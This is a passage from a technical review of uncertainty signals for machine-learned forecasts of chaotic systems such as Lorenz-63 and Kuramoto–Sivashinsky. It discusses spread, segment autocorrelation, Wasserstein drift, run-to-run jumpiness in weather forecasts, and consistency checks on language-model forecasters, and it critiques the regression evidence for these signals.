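Noise is the simplest cause of low autocorrelation, but a system's other variables can also lower it. In Lorenz-63, the first variable after one step is roughly 0.75 times its old value plus 0.25 times the second variable. If the two are independent and have equal variance across the local ensemble, the first variable's autocorrelation is about 0.95, even though the system has no noise.

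Another cause is folding, in which the system brings distant states together. If $x_t = x_{t-1}^2$, then members at −1, 0 and 1 move to 1, 0 and 1. The correlation is zero, although each later state follows exactly from the earlier one. For a bell-shaped local ensemble with centre $c$ (above zero) and width $s$, the same rule gives

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/(2c^2)}}$$

With $c = 1$, the autocorrelation is 0.998 for a width of 0.1 and 0.82 for a width of 1. Looser matching lowers the autocorrelation here but raised it in the linear system. A low value may therefore mean either that the matches are poor and cover a region where the system bends sharply, or that they are so close that noise accounts for most of the remaining differences.

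Some dangerous situations produce a high correlation instead. The Lorenz-63 attractor has two wings, and *Watch your neighbors* (2026) describes the region where a trajectory heads for one or the other as strongly unstable. Suppose the divide is at 0, and four members at −2, −1, 1 and 2 move to −10, −10, 10 and 10. The correlation is 0.95 because each member stayed on its own side. But a forecast that starts slightly on the wrong side will end up in the wrong wing.

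Like spread, segment autocorrelation misses any constant error that all the members share, because the formula subtracts the mean at each step. A model that adds 5 to every later state has the same autocorrelation as one that does not. In a rollout, the history soon consists of the model's own predictions. If those are wrong, the program will find segments that match the wrong state, and their autocorrelation may be normal.

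### Measuring error growth directly

A more direct approach is to disturb the model's input slightly and measure how much the output changes, which needs no ground truth. *Staying on the Attractor* (Dai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) did this with learned models of three-dimensional turbulence. They searched for the small disturbance that grew most over one step and called its growth factor the worst-direction amplification. They then ran each model until its energy left a physically plausible range or the flow stopped changing.

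| How the model was trained | Worst-direction amplification | Steps before failure |
|---|---|---|
| With extra examples chosen by probing the physics solver | 3.17 | 18 |
| On one-step predictions only | 2.86 | 13 |
| With noise added to the inputs | 2.61 | 29 |
| On inputs that the model had predicted itself | 2.28 | 24 |
| With extra examples chosen by attacking the model | 2.10 | 76 |
| On four-step forecasts | 1.16 | 259 |
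| With both kinds of extra examples and states from the model's own rollouts | 1.01 | 721 |

The rank correlation between amplification and time to failure was −0.93. One-step error did not predict failure. The model that lasted longest had a one-step loss 1.7 times that of the model trained only on one-step predictions. The largest amplification found in the physics solver was 1.036, so most of the learned models amplified errors that the real flow would not.

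*Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) explains why one-step accuracy can matter so little. If each step multiplies the existing error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$, the error after $n$ steps is at most

$$E_n \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit after ten steps is about 0.01 for $L = 1.01$ and about 20 for $L = 2.86$.

The correlation of −0.93 is based on seven training configurations with one run each, which Dai and colleagues say is too few to establish a law. Results also varied between runs: the four-step model in the table lasted 259 steps, but two others trained the same way with different seeds failed after 52 and 89.

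The direction of the disturbance also matters. Along a random direction, amplification was between 1.01 and 1.04 for all seven models and did not distinguish the good models from the bad. A local ensemble varies only in the directions in which its samples differ, so a growth factor estimated from it could easily miss the direction of greatest amplification.

A model can have low amplification and still be useless. For example, a model that returns its input unchanged has an amplification of exactly 1 in every direction. Dai and colleagues saw failures close to this. One version kept its energy in the plausible range for 674 steps, but its flow had stopped changing by step 86.

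Measuring the growth of small disturbances over a single step can also mislead. Biswas (2026), in *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models*, compared five types of network on three chaotic systems and measured this growth on two of them. Over one step from true states, the LSTM appeared to shrink disturbances. Over many steps of its own rollout, it amplified them more than most of the other networks. Biswas attributes this to the LSTM's relatively large errors at each step, which carried it to states where it behaved differently.

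Measuring growth along the rollout avoids that problem and also needs no ground truth. But both studies used growth mainly to compare models, and did not test whether it predicts which of a single model's forecasts will become inaccurate early.

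## Disagreement between predictions of the same moment

A segment forecaster predicts each moment of a rollout more than once. With two-step segments, Tuesday's river level is the second step of the Monday–Tuesday segments and the first step of the Tuesday–Wednesday segments. Both sets of samples are predictions of the same river level, so their distributions should roughly agree. Wasserstein drift measures how far apart the two distributions are, and Wyrod and colleagues treat an increase as a sign of growing uncertainty or inconsistency.

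Weather forecasters have long watched for a similar disagreement between yesterday's and today's forecasts for Saturday. More recently, researchers have asked language models that forecast events several logically related questions and checked whether the answers are consistent. Researchers have compared both kinds of disagreement with real outcomes, and the results help show what can be inferred about error from drift.

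### Measuring the drift

The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement needed to turn one set of samples into another. Wyrod and colleagues use the version that minimizes the average squared distance the samples move, then takes the square root. For two equally large sets of single numbers, sorting both sets and pairing them in order gives this minimum. Suppose three Monday–Tuesday segments put Tuesday's level at 5.7, 5.9 and 6.1 m, and three Tuesday–Wednesday segments put it at 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2 m. The paired differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 m. Their mean square is about 0.047, and the drift is the square root of that, about 0.22 m.

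If both distributions are bell curves for a single variable, the distance depends only on their means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and their standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$:

$$W^2 = (m_1-m_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

For example, one distribution might have a mean of 6.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the other a mean of 6.3 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The squared distance is then 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so the drift is 0.5 m. The difference in standard deviations contributes more to it than the difference in means.

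Sorting doesn't work for states with several variables, so Wyrod and colleagues used a standard algorithm that approximates the pairing with the smallest total distance. The algorithm gives one number for the whole state, whereas spread and segment autocorrelation give one for each variable.

Even a perfect model would show some drift because of how the program selects segments. The first set of samples covers a range of levels that could follow Monday's, while the second clusters around the level the program picked as its forecast. In the bell-curve example, the program could have picked 6.3 m from a range centred on 6.0 m, and the drift of 0.5 m would come entirely from the selection. Both differences can be larger when the range is wider, so drift partly repeats the information in the spread.

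Drift also depends on error growth. Suppose the system has no noise, the matched segments always start with a standard deviation of $s$, and small differences grow by a factor $a$ in one step. The last states then have a standard deviation of $as$ and the next segments start with $s$, so if the means agree, the drift is $|a-1|\,s$. Faster growth produces more drift, but so does faster shrinkage. For example, growth factors of 1.5 and 0.5 both give a drift of $0.5s$.

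### The signed running total

Wyrod and colleagues wanted a signal that tracks the accumulated error of a rollout, which can fall as well as rise. A sum of distances can only rise, so they gave each distance a sign, negative if the ensemble variance is lower at the next step than at the current one and positive otherwise. The signal is the running total of these signed distances, as in this invented example.

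| Step | Drift | Ensemble variance now | Ensemble variance at the next step | Signed drift | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | +0.1 | 0.2 |

The largest disagreement, at step 3, lowers the total because the variance happens to fall there. The spread alone determines the sign, so the signed total is not an independent check on the spread.

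The sign also doesn't reliably show whether errors are growing. The program matches segments afresh at every step, so the ensemble keeps returning to a narrow width. If the matching is always equally tight and there is no noise, the variance at each step reflects only the growth over that step. For example, if small errors triple in one step and double in the next, the variance falls from $9s^2$ to $4s^2$, and the rule subtracts the drift even though errors are still growing.

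Like the other two signals, drift does not detect errors that all the samples share. Successive segments may therefore agree closely even after a Lorenz-63 rollout has entered the wrong wing of the attractor.

### Distance from the training data

Drift compares the model's samples with each other, whereas a measure of unfamiliarity compares the current input with the training data, so the two can disagree. For example, a river may rise above its historical maximum while successive segments agree on what happens next. Conversely, a Lorenz-63 state near the divide between the wings may be common in the training data and still produce a lot of drift.

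*When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure unfamiliarity without labels, although the study had a different purpose. It examined add-ons that give a forecaster information from the training record, for example by looking up similar past situations. The researchers tried two label-free statistics for predicting when such an add-on would reduce the error.

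One is the p-value of a standard test for whether a series tends to return to a stable level. A high value suggests that trends or wandering dominate the series. Cakiroglu and colleagues computed it from the training data alone, so it does not change with the current input.

The other statistic, the out-of-vocabulary rate, does measure distance from the training data. The program sorts each variable's values into five levels and divides the series into overlapping runs of three, which gives 125 possible patterns, such as "low, high, low". For each variable, it calculates the share of patterns in the new inputs that never occurred in training, and it takes the highest share as the rate.

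Cakiroglu and colleagues compared both statistics with the change in forecast error when retrieval is added, across 84 combinations of dataset, forecaster and forecast length. The rank correlation was 0.37 for the trend test and 0.11 for the out-of-vocabulary rate. On the five datasets for which they used every variable, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.50. Because these correlations are with the change in error, they don't show that forecasts from unfamiliar inputs have larger errors.

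The evidence is weak even for that purpose. A rule based on both statistics correctly predicted whether retrieval would help in 76% of the combinations, compared with 69% for always guessing the more common outcome. The difference is six combinations and could easily be due to chance. The rule did not generalize to a large collection of retail sales records.

A segment forecaster already computes the distance between the observed history and the nearest sampled segment, which is a rough measure of how unfamiliar that history is to the model. A large distance at the start of a forecast means the model rarely generates states like the present one. The measure is much less useful during a rollout, because the history then consists of the model's own samples, which usually have other samples nearby.

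### Jumpiness in weather forecasts

Weather services usually issue a new global forecast every six to twelve hours, so they predict the same moment many times. Meteorologists call large changes between these forecasts jumpiness or run-to-run inconsistency. Anyone can measure the changes before the weather arrives, and many forecasters are more confident when successive forecasts are similar. The tests of this idea described here all used physics-based models.

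Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, tested whether disagreement between successive forecasts signals lower accuracy and whether trends across them tend to continue. If Monday's forecast for Friday was 10 °C and Tuesday's was 8 °C, a forecaster who extends the trend would expect Friday to be colder than 8 °C. Such rules are hard to test because weather services keep changing their models, so Hamill used 23 years of forecasts from one unchanged version of a US model. The test covered temperatures about 1.5 km above sea level on 2,070 days from January to March. Extending the trend had little value, and disagreement between successive forecasts gave only a little information about their accuracy.

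Ensembles should be more consistent than single forecasts, but they can also jump from one run to the next. About a week before 23 February 2008, one ECMWF forecast for that day had a ridge of high pressure over the UK, the next had a much more westerly flow, and the third had the ridge again. The ensemble average followed the same pattern. This case led to a 2009 study, which Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson summarise in *Forecast Inconsistencies*. The study used two and a half years of forecasts from ECMWF and the UK Met Office, and counted a "flip" whenever the change over twelve hours was more than half its typical size. Two flips in opposite directions counted as a "flip-flop".

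They tested whether jumpy forecasts were worse by grouping three summers of ECMWF forecasts for north-western Europe, first by the number of consecutive flips, from none to three, and then by ensemble spread. The spread predicted error well, but the number of flips was only weakly related to error. Zsótér and colleagues point out that successive forecasts form a kind of ensemble whose members start at different times. Jumpiness is the spread of that ensemble, which has only a few members, most of them out of date.

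These measures use a single forecast or the ensemble mean. Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger (2020), in *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, compared whole ensembles, which makes their measure closer to Wasserstein drift. For two ensembles $f$ and $g$, the divergence is

$$d(f,g) = \overline{|f_i-g_j|} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{|f_i-f_j|} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{|g_i-g_j|}$$

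where each bar is an average over all pairs of members. The first term is the average distance between a member of one ensemble and a member of the other, and the other two terms subtract the distances within each ensemble. With members at 1 and 3 in one ensemble and at 4 and 6 in the other, the divergence is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. It is zero when the two ensembles have the same distribution.

They applied this to forecasts for 361 winter days, made up to 15 days ahead. These covered two large-scale weather patterns, the North Atlantic Oscillation and Scandinavian blocking (high pressure over Scandinavia that obstructs the usual westerly flow). The largest jumps between ensembles tended to occur seven to nine days ahead. At longer lead times the jumps became smaller, because the ensembles had lost most of their information about the starting state and reproduced the normal range of winter weather.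 Two successive ensembles can therefore agree closely because neither has any skill.

Forecasts for 14 December 2018 show that a jump can also be misleading. The ensemble from 5 December strongly favoured blocking, the one from 7 December moved away from it, and the one from 9 December returned to it. Blocking did occur, but the 7 December forecast matched the actual weather up to 11 December more closely than the 5 December forecast, which predicted the right pattern for 14 December but the wrong development leading up to it. Richardson (2024), in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, a thesis that includes this work, notes that the study did not examine how jumpiness relates to error.

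A later study, *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024), used 139 cases from 2019 to 2021 and ensembles from ECMWF, the Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). Each case had at least six successive forecasts, issued twelve hours apart, of a storm's position at one moment. The study measured how far the predicted position jumped to the left or right of the storm's path from one forecast to the next, because this sideways position largely determines where the storm comes ashore. The table shows how strongly the newer forecast's error correlated with the latest jump and with the newer ensemble's spread.

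| Lead time of the newer forecast | ECMWF: jump | ECMWF: spread | Met Office: jump | Met Office: spread | NCEP: jump | NCEP: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 84 hours | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 96 hours | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| 108 hours | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Spread had the higher correlation in eleven of the twelve comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Richardson and colleagues conclude that users should not rely on consistency between successive forecasts as a measure of confidence. (Their exact measure could not be used in real time, because it takes left and right from the storm's observed path. A forecaster could use the predicted path instead.)

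The cases with the largest jumps between runs also differed between centres. Over three days in August 2020, ECMWF's forecasts for Hurricane Laura alternated between the western and central Gulf coast, while the other two ensembles alternated less. If difficult weather caused most of the jumps, all three ensembles should have jumped for the same storms. Richardson and colleagues think that faults in the individual models or a shortage of members are more likely causes. A small ensemble is a rough sample of the possible tracks, so its mean can move between runs by chance.

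### Why a good forecaster must revise

Low correlations are what one would expect if forecasters make good use of new observations. Let $f_1$ be an early forecast, $f_2$ a later one and $y$ the truth. The early error is the sum of the later error and the revision:

$$y-f_1 = (y-f_2) + (f_2-f_1)$$

Suppose the forecasts are unbiased and the later one makes the best use of everything known by then, including the early forecast. Its error must then be uncorrelated with the revision. If large upward revisions tended to go too far, for example, the forecaster could improve the later forecast by shrinking them. Without any correlation, the variances add:

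$$\operatorname{Var}(y-f_1) = \operatorname{Var}(y-f_2) + \operatorname{Var}(f_2-f_1)$$

If the error variance falls from 4 to 1 as the event approaches, the revisions must have a total variance of 3, whether the forecaster makes one large revision or many small ones. With three revisions of equal variance, each has a variance of 1, so the typical revision is as large as the typical error of the final forecast.

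The next table compares this forecaster with two others. The stubborn forecaster never changes its early forecast. The noisy forecaster makes each forecast without using the previous one, so the early and late errors are independent and the variance of the revision is the sum of their variances, 4 + 1 = 5.

| Forecaster | Early error variance | Late error variance | Total variance of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
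| Makes the best use of new information | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Stubborn | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Noisy | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The stubborn forecaster is the most consistent but ends up with the largest errors. The other two end up equally accurate, although one revises more than the other. The amount of revision therefore does not determine the error, and a forecaster who is wrong from the start and never revises shows no drift.

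This also explains why extending trends didn't work in Hamill's test. If yesterday's revision predicted today's, the forecaster should have made both revisions yesterday. For the same reason, some flip-flops are normal. When upward and downward revisions are equally likely, half of all revisions will reverse the direction of the previous one.

A revision tells us much more about the old forecast's error than about the new one's. For the forecaster whose error variance falls from 4 to 1, the revision's correlation with the early error is $\sqrt{3/4}$, or about 0.87, and its correlation with the remaining error is zero. After a large jump, yesterday's forecast was probably poor, but today's may be good. The size of the jump can still be somewhat correlated with the size of the remaining error, because unsettled weather can make both larger. That would account for small positive correlations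 like those in the cyclone study.

Richardson and colleagues averaged the jumps over each series of forecasts and compared them with the average error across all lead times. The correlations rose to between 0.54 and 0.67, but those averages include the early forecasts that the later ones corrected. When they subtracted the overall change from the first forecast to the last, which left mainly the flip-flops, the correlations were between −0.30 and −0.01.

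They also found that the average jump roughly equalled the average fall in error from one forecast to the next. This is the counterpart of the variance equation for their measures. Even a large revision may bring only a modest improvement. Five days ahead, ECMWF's mean position had a typical error of about 175 km to the side of the storm's path, and it moved by about 80 km in the next forecast. If the variance equation holds and the errors follow bell curves, the typical error falls to $\sqrt{175^2-80^2}$, or about 156 km, so a move of 80 km reduces it by only about 19 km.

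Richardson found that ECMWF's forecasts of whether a tropical storm would form were jumpiest in the central and eastern Atlantic, where they were also more skilful, and for storms that the ensemble had begun to predict further in advance. An ensemble that gives a storm almost no chance until the last moment has little opportunity to jump.

People can also make forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate. Hurricane forecasters sometimes move the official track only part of the way towards a new model forecast, so that they won't have to move it back twelve hours later. This may help the public, who can lose confidence in forecasts that keep changing, but it makes small changes in the official track weaker evidence that the models agree.

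New observations can justify revising a forecast, but none arrive during a rollout. When a segment forecaster changes its description of the same moment, the Wasserstein drift therefore comes from the selection of segments, error growth or inconsistency in the model. However, a model, like the stubborn forecaster, can settle on a wrong state and show very little drift.

### Consistency checks on language-model forecasters

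Language models that forecast events usually give a probability, such as a 30% chance that a party will win an election. If the model also gives a 60% chance that the party will not win, we can tell before the election that at least one of the two answers is wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether such inconsistencies could indicate how accurate a forecaster is.

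The dataset had 242 questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the answers became known between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. A language model then turned the questions into groups of related questions for ten checks. In the simplest check, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. In a more demanding one, the probability of $P$ multiplied by the probability of $Q$ given $P$ must equal the probability that both $P$ and $Q$ occur.

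The forecasters used eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most answered 5,000 groups of questions, with each question asked separately. The main measure of inconsistency was the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities in a simulated market. If a model gives probabilities $p$ and $q$ to an event and its opposite, this profit is

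$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

When two probabilities should total 1, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01 on the first measure of inconsistency, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss the total by the same amount but score about 0.057, because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 or 1. A second measure compares the inconsistency with the random variation expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulation.

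They compared both measures with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. Averaged over all ten checks, the trading measure had a correlation of 0.62 on the prediction-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The second measure had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.

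Individual checks varied considerably. The table gives the correlations for the trading measure and shows which checks a forecaster would pass by answering 50% to everything.

| Check | Always answering 50% | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question in different words | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "P and Q" compared with P and Q | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
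| "P or Q" split into P and "Q but not P" | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Probability of Q given P | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A chain of two conditional probabilities | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A forecaster can pass seven of the ten checks by always answering 50%, without knowing anything about the events. The three checks that this strategy fails had the highest correlations on the news questions. Of the other seven, only the "P and Q" check had a correlation above 0.21. This suggests that a consistency check is more useful when a forecaster cannot pass it by always answering 50%, though the pattern was less clear on the prediction-site questions.

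Each data point in these correlations is a whole forecaster, so the correlations do not show whether a model's inconsistent answers are more likely to be wrong than its consistent ones. There were also few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues excluded any that scored worse than always answering 50%. They acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the trading measure.

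They also tried making a forecaster more consistent by replacing its answers with the nearest mutually consistent probabilities. This improved its results on the consistency checks they had corrected for, but did not reliably improve its results on other checks or its accuracy. If greater consistency caused greater accuracy, the correction should have made the forecaster more accurate.

Later studies have found a similar gap. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models 14 related questions about a share's price movement the next day, for each of 100 combinations of share and date. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either, although the first two add up to 0.7833. The profit a bettor could guarantee from such inconsistencies varied across models by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged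 only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

That is strong evidence that consistency can help rank models on this task. But it is less useful for judging how good any one model is, because inconsistency also depended on the question's wording, and adding irrelevant details could increase it tenfold in the same model. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

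Training a model to forecast can make its predictions more consistent overall but less consistent in some respects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on forecasting questions, then ran Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. Inconsistency fell by 15% on the trading measure and by 4% on the other, but the model became worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1.

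In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to correct the forecasts of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model they supplied with search results. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite or a version with a lower threshold. The test set contained 1,587 original questions, and the table shows how each correction changed the results.

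| Correction | Change in violations of probabilities that must sum to 1 | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −100% | −2.8% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without extra training | −100% | +4.0% |
| Average ten forecasts of each question | −42% | −6.6% |
| Use a model trained to reconcile them from the forecaster's reasoning | −86% | −9.3% |

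Two methods removed every violation, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other made it worse. Averaging ten forecasts removed less than half of the inconsistency but improved accuracy more than either method. The trained model did best because its input included the reasoning behind each probability. Without that text, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Two conflicting probabilities show that something is wrong, but deciding which one to change takes information about the event.

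## The three signals combined on two chaotic systems

Spread, segment autocorrelation and Wasserstein drift each miss some errors, but they respond to different features of the samples, so combining them might work better than using any one alone. Wyrod and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced the signals, posted on 30 December 2025. Within a forecast, the three signals together tracked the error much more closely than any single signal. But the researchers derived the weights from the true errors, which a user would not have.

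### Two systems and one forecaster

Lorenz-63 began as a simplified model of convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below. Its three variables follow

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=10(Y-X),\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=X(28-Z)-Y,\qquad \frac{dZ}{dt}=XY-\tfrac{8}{3}Z$$

A trajectory circles one wing of the attractor for a while and then crosses to the other. Wyrod and colleagues simulated the system for 100,000 time units. They used about a million two-step windows from the first quarter of the simulation for training and started 500 test forecasts from points in the rest. Each forecast ran for 10 time units (400 steps), or about nine Lyapunov times.

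The second system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, describes unstable flame fronts, thin liquid films running down a slope and some chemical waves:

$$u_t=-u_{xx}-u_{xxxx}-u\,u_x$$

Here $u$ is the height or speed of the wave at position $x$, and each subscript marks a derivative in time or position. The second-derivative term makes long waves grow, the fourth-derivative term damps short ones, and the term $u\,u_x$ moves energy from long waves to short ones. Edson, Bunder and colleagues (2019) show in *Lyapunov exponents of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky PDE* that a short line produces a steady travelling wave and a longer one produces chaos. Wyrod and colleagues used a line of length 50 and again ran forecasts of 10 time units from 500 unseen starting points, this time in 100 steps.

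Forecasting ten time units ahead is much easier for this equation than for Lorenz-63. A formula that Edson and colleagues fitted to their results gives a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.08 at this length, so one Lyapunov time is about 12 time units. Over the whole forecast, chaos alone would multiply a small error by about 2.3, compared with about 8,500 in Lorenz-63 if the error could stay small enough to keep growing exponentially.

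The forecaster was a variational autoencoder (a kind of generative model) built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Wyrod and colleagues computed the signals using the pool of two-step segments and the matching procedure described earlier.

### What the regressions found

For each of the 500 starting points, they fitted a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the signals that comes closest to the known errors:

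$$e_t \approx w_0 + w_1 V_t + w_2 A_t + w_3 D_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the mean absolute error at step $t$, $V_t$ is the ensemble variance, $A_t$ is the segment autocorrelation and $D_t$ is the running total of signed drift. They also fitted three regressions on one signal each. They then measured the correlation between the fitted and actual errors over the steps of each forecast.

The median correlation over the 500 forecasts was above 0.7 on both systems with all three signals, compared with at most 0.51 on either system with a single signal. In a second test, Wyrod and colleagues averaged ten independent realizations for each of 50 starting points before fitting the regressions, and the median with all three signals rose to at least 0.84.

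A correlation of 0.51 means the regression accounts for 26% of the variance of the error within a forecast. At a correlation of 0.7 it accounts for 49%, but its typical miss is still 71% as large as it would be if we guessed the forecast's average error at every step. Combining two unrelated signals could produce about the same improvement, from 0.51 to 0.7. If each signal has a correlation of 0.5 with the error and none with the other signal, together they reach $\sqrt{0.25+0.25}$, or about 0.71.

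These results suggest that, in two very different systems, some weighted sum of the signals rises and falls with the error during a forecast and fits it better than any one signal does. Wyrod and colleagues describe the correlations as cross-validated, meaning they checked each fit on data not used to make it. They don't say how they divided the data, how many segments they kept in each local ensemble, or how many steps of each forecast the regressions covered.

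### Weights fitted to known errors

Each forecast had its own regression, so the weights could differ between forecasts, even in sign. Here are two invented forecasts with one signal.

| Step | Forecast A: signal | Forecast A: error | Forecast B: signal | Forecast B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 30 |

A regression fits each forecast perfectly. In A the error equals the signal, and in B it equals 40 minus ten times the signal. But a user who learned the weights from A and applied them to B would predict errors of 3, 2 and 1, when the real errors were 10, 20 and 30.

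Correlations within forecasts also can't show which forecasts are worse. The errors in B are ten times those in A, but each regression adjusts to the error level of its own forecast. A user deciding whether to trust tonight's forecast needs to compare it with other forecasts, and Wyrod and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

They could test both points without new forecasts by fitting one set of weights to 250 of the starting points and using it, unchanged, to predict the errors of the other 250. If the correlation stayed near 0.7, the weights would transfer, at least between starting points in the same system. The 500 sets of weights they already have would give an early indication. For example, if the weight on autocorrelation were positive in half the forecasts and negative in the other half, a user could not know which sign to use.

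### Errors that grow with lead time

Two quantities that both increase during a forecast will be correlated even if neither contains any information about the other. Suppose an error and a signal each climb steadily from 0 to 1, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to each. A steady climb from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, and the noise has a variance of 0.04. The correlation is then

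$$\frac{0.083}{0.083+0.04}\approx 0.68$$

This is close to the correlation that Wyrod and colleagues found with all three signals, although here the signal shows only how long the forecast has been running. Averaging ten runs reduces the noise variance to 0.004 but leaves the climb unchanged, so the correlation rises to about 0.95. The increase from 0.7 to 0.84 in the averaged test could have a similar cause.

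The running total of drift is more exposed to this problem than the other two signals. The program builds a new local ensemble at each step, so spread and autocorrelation have no obvious reason to climb as long as the forecast stays on the attractor. The drift total carries over from step to step and may climb, fall or wander. If it has a steady trend, the combined regression can use it to infer lead time, and might do better than spread alone mainly for that reason.

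Even without a steady trend, a running total can produce high correlations by chance. Two independent random walks, each a running total of random steps, typically have a correlation of about 0.49 in magnitude. Neighbouring steps of a forecast are also very similar, so 400 steps amount to far fewer than 400 independent ones. Fitting three useless signals would typically give a correlation of about 0.09 with 400 independent steps, but about 0.58 with only ten. Cross-validation prevents this only if the data left out are far enough from the data used in the fit.

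One way to measure all these effects is to pair the signals from one starting point with the errors from another and repeat the regressions. The mismatched signals contain no information about those errors, so any remaining correlation comes from lead time or chance. A median of 0.7 for the true pairs would be impressive if the mismatched pairs had a median of 0.3, but not if they had a median of 0.65.

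Peña (2026), in *Logit-Koopman coordinates for scale-resolved forecast-error growth*, used a similar test to compare errors at three spatial scales in 200 forecasts. In the version of the system with only slow variables, the average error curves for the three scales had correlations of 0.995 to 0.999 over lead time. Peña points out that independent errors would also be almost perfectly correlated if they followed the same kind of growth curve. When Peña removed the shared growth by comparing forecasts with each other at each early lead time, the correlations fell to between 0.50 and 0.57. Shuffling whole forecasts between scales reduced these correlations to almost zero but did not change the correlations between the average curves.

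The same comparison would work for the three signals. At step 50, for example, there are 500 errors and 500 values of each signal, all at the same lead time. Correlating the errors with each signal across starting points at a fixed step would show whether the signals identify the forecasts that go bad early, which lead time alone cannot do. Forecasts that start far enough apart are close to independent. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), errors in successive weather forecasts started six days apart had a correlation below 0.01 at lead times up to 15 days, and 0.08 at 35 days.

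Other evidence suggests that spread may pass such a test in some systems. In *DiffusionRollout*, Yoo, Koo and colleagues (2026) trained generative models to predict the next six states of a system from the previous four. On four equations, the spread of the samples was strongly correlated with the error. The error also tended to grow with distance from the four known states, so lead time may account for part of the correlation. But they also fed predictions back into the model only up to the last state whose spread was below a threshold, and this reduced the error compared with always using all six. A comparison with always keeping a fixed number of states, such as the first three, would show how much of the gain requires the spread.

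### Where the forecast is on the attractor

The program matches on a single state, so if the pool of segments stays fixed, the local ensemble depends only on the forecast's current state. Two forecasts that pass through the same state then have the same spread and autocorrelation, even if one is accurate and the other is in the wrong wing of the attractor.

These signals can still be correlated with the error, because some places on the attractor have larger errors than others. This happens even after a forecast has lost all skill. In the Lorenz-63 tests, the average errors of all the models that Wyrod and colleagues compared had levelled off by the end of the second Lyapunov time, with about seven still to go. Suppose that by then the truth $y$ is unrelated to the forecast $\hat{x}$ and has mean $m$ and variance $v$. The expected squared error is

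$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{x}-y)^2\big]=(\hat{x}-m)^2+v$$

A forecast near the centre of the attractor therefore tends to have a smaller error than one near the edge. If $v$ is 1, the expected squared error is 1 at the centre and 5 at two standard deviations from it. Any signal that tends to be larger near the edge will correlate with the error, even though the forecast is equally worthless in both places.

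On the river networks, predicted flow alone ranked errors almost as well as the spread did. The equivalent baseline here is a regression that uses only features of the predicted state, such as its distance from the centre and which wing it is in. *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts* (2025) suggests another baseline, grouping forecast errors on the Lorenz system by two indices of the local dynamics. If adding the three signals to such baselines did not improve predictions of the error, a user could skip the segment model and look up the typical error for each part of the attractor.

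On the other hand, the regressions may underestimate what spread and autocorrelation can do, because they use the total error. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, split the error at each step into two parts:

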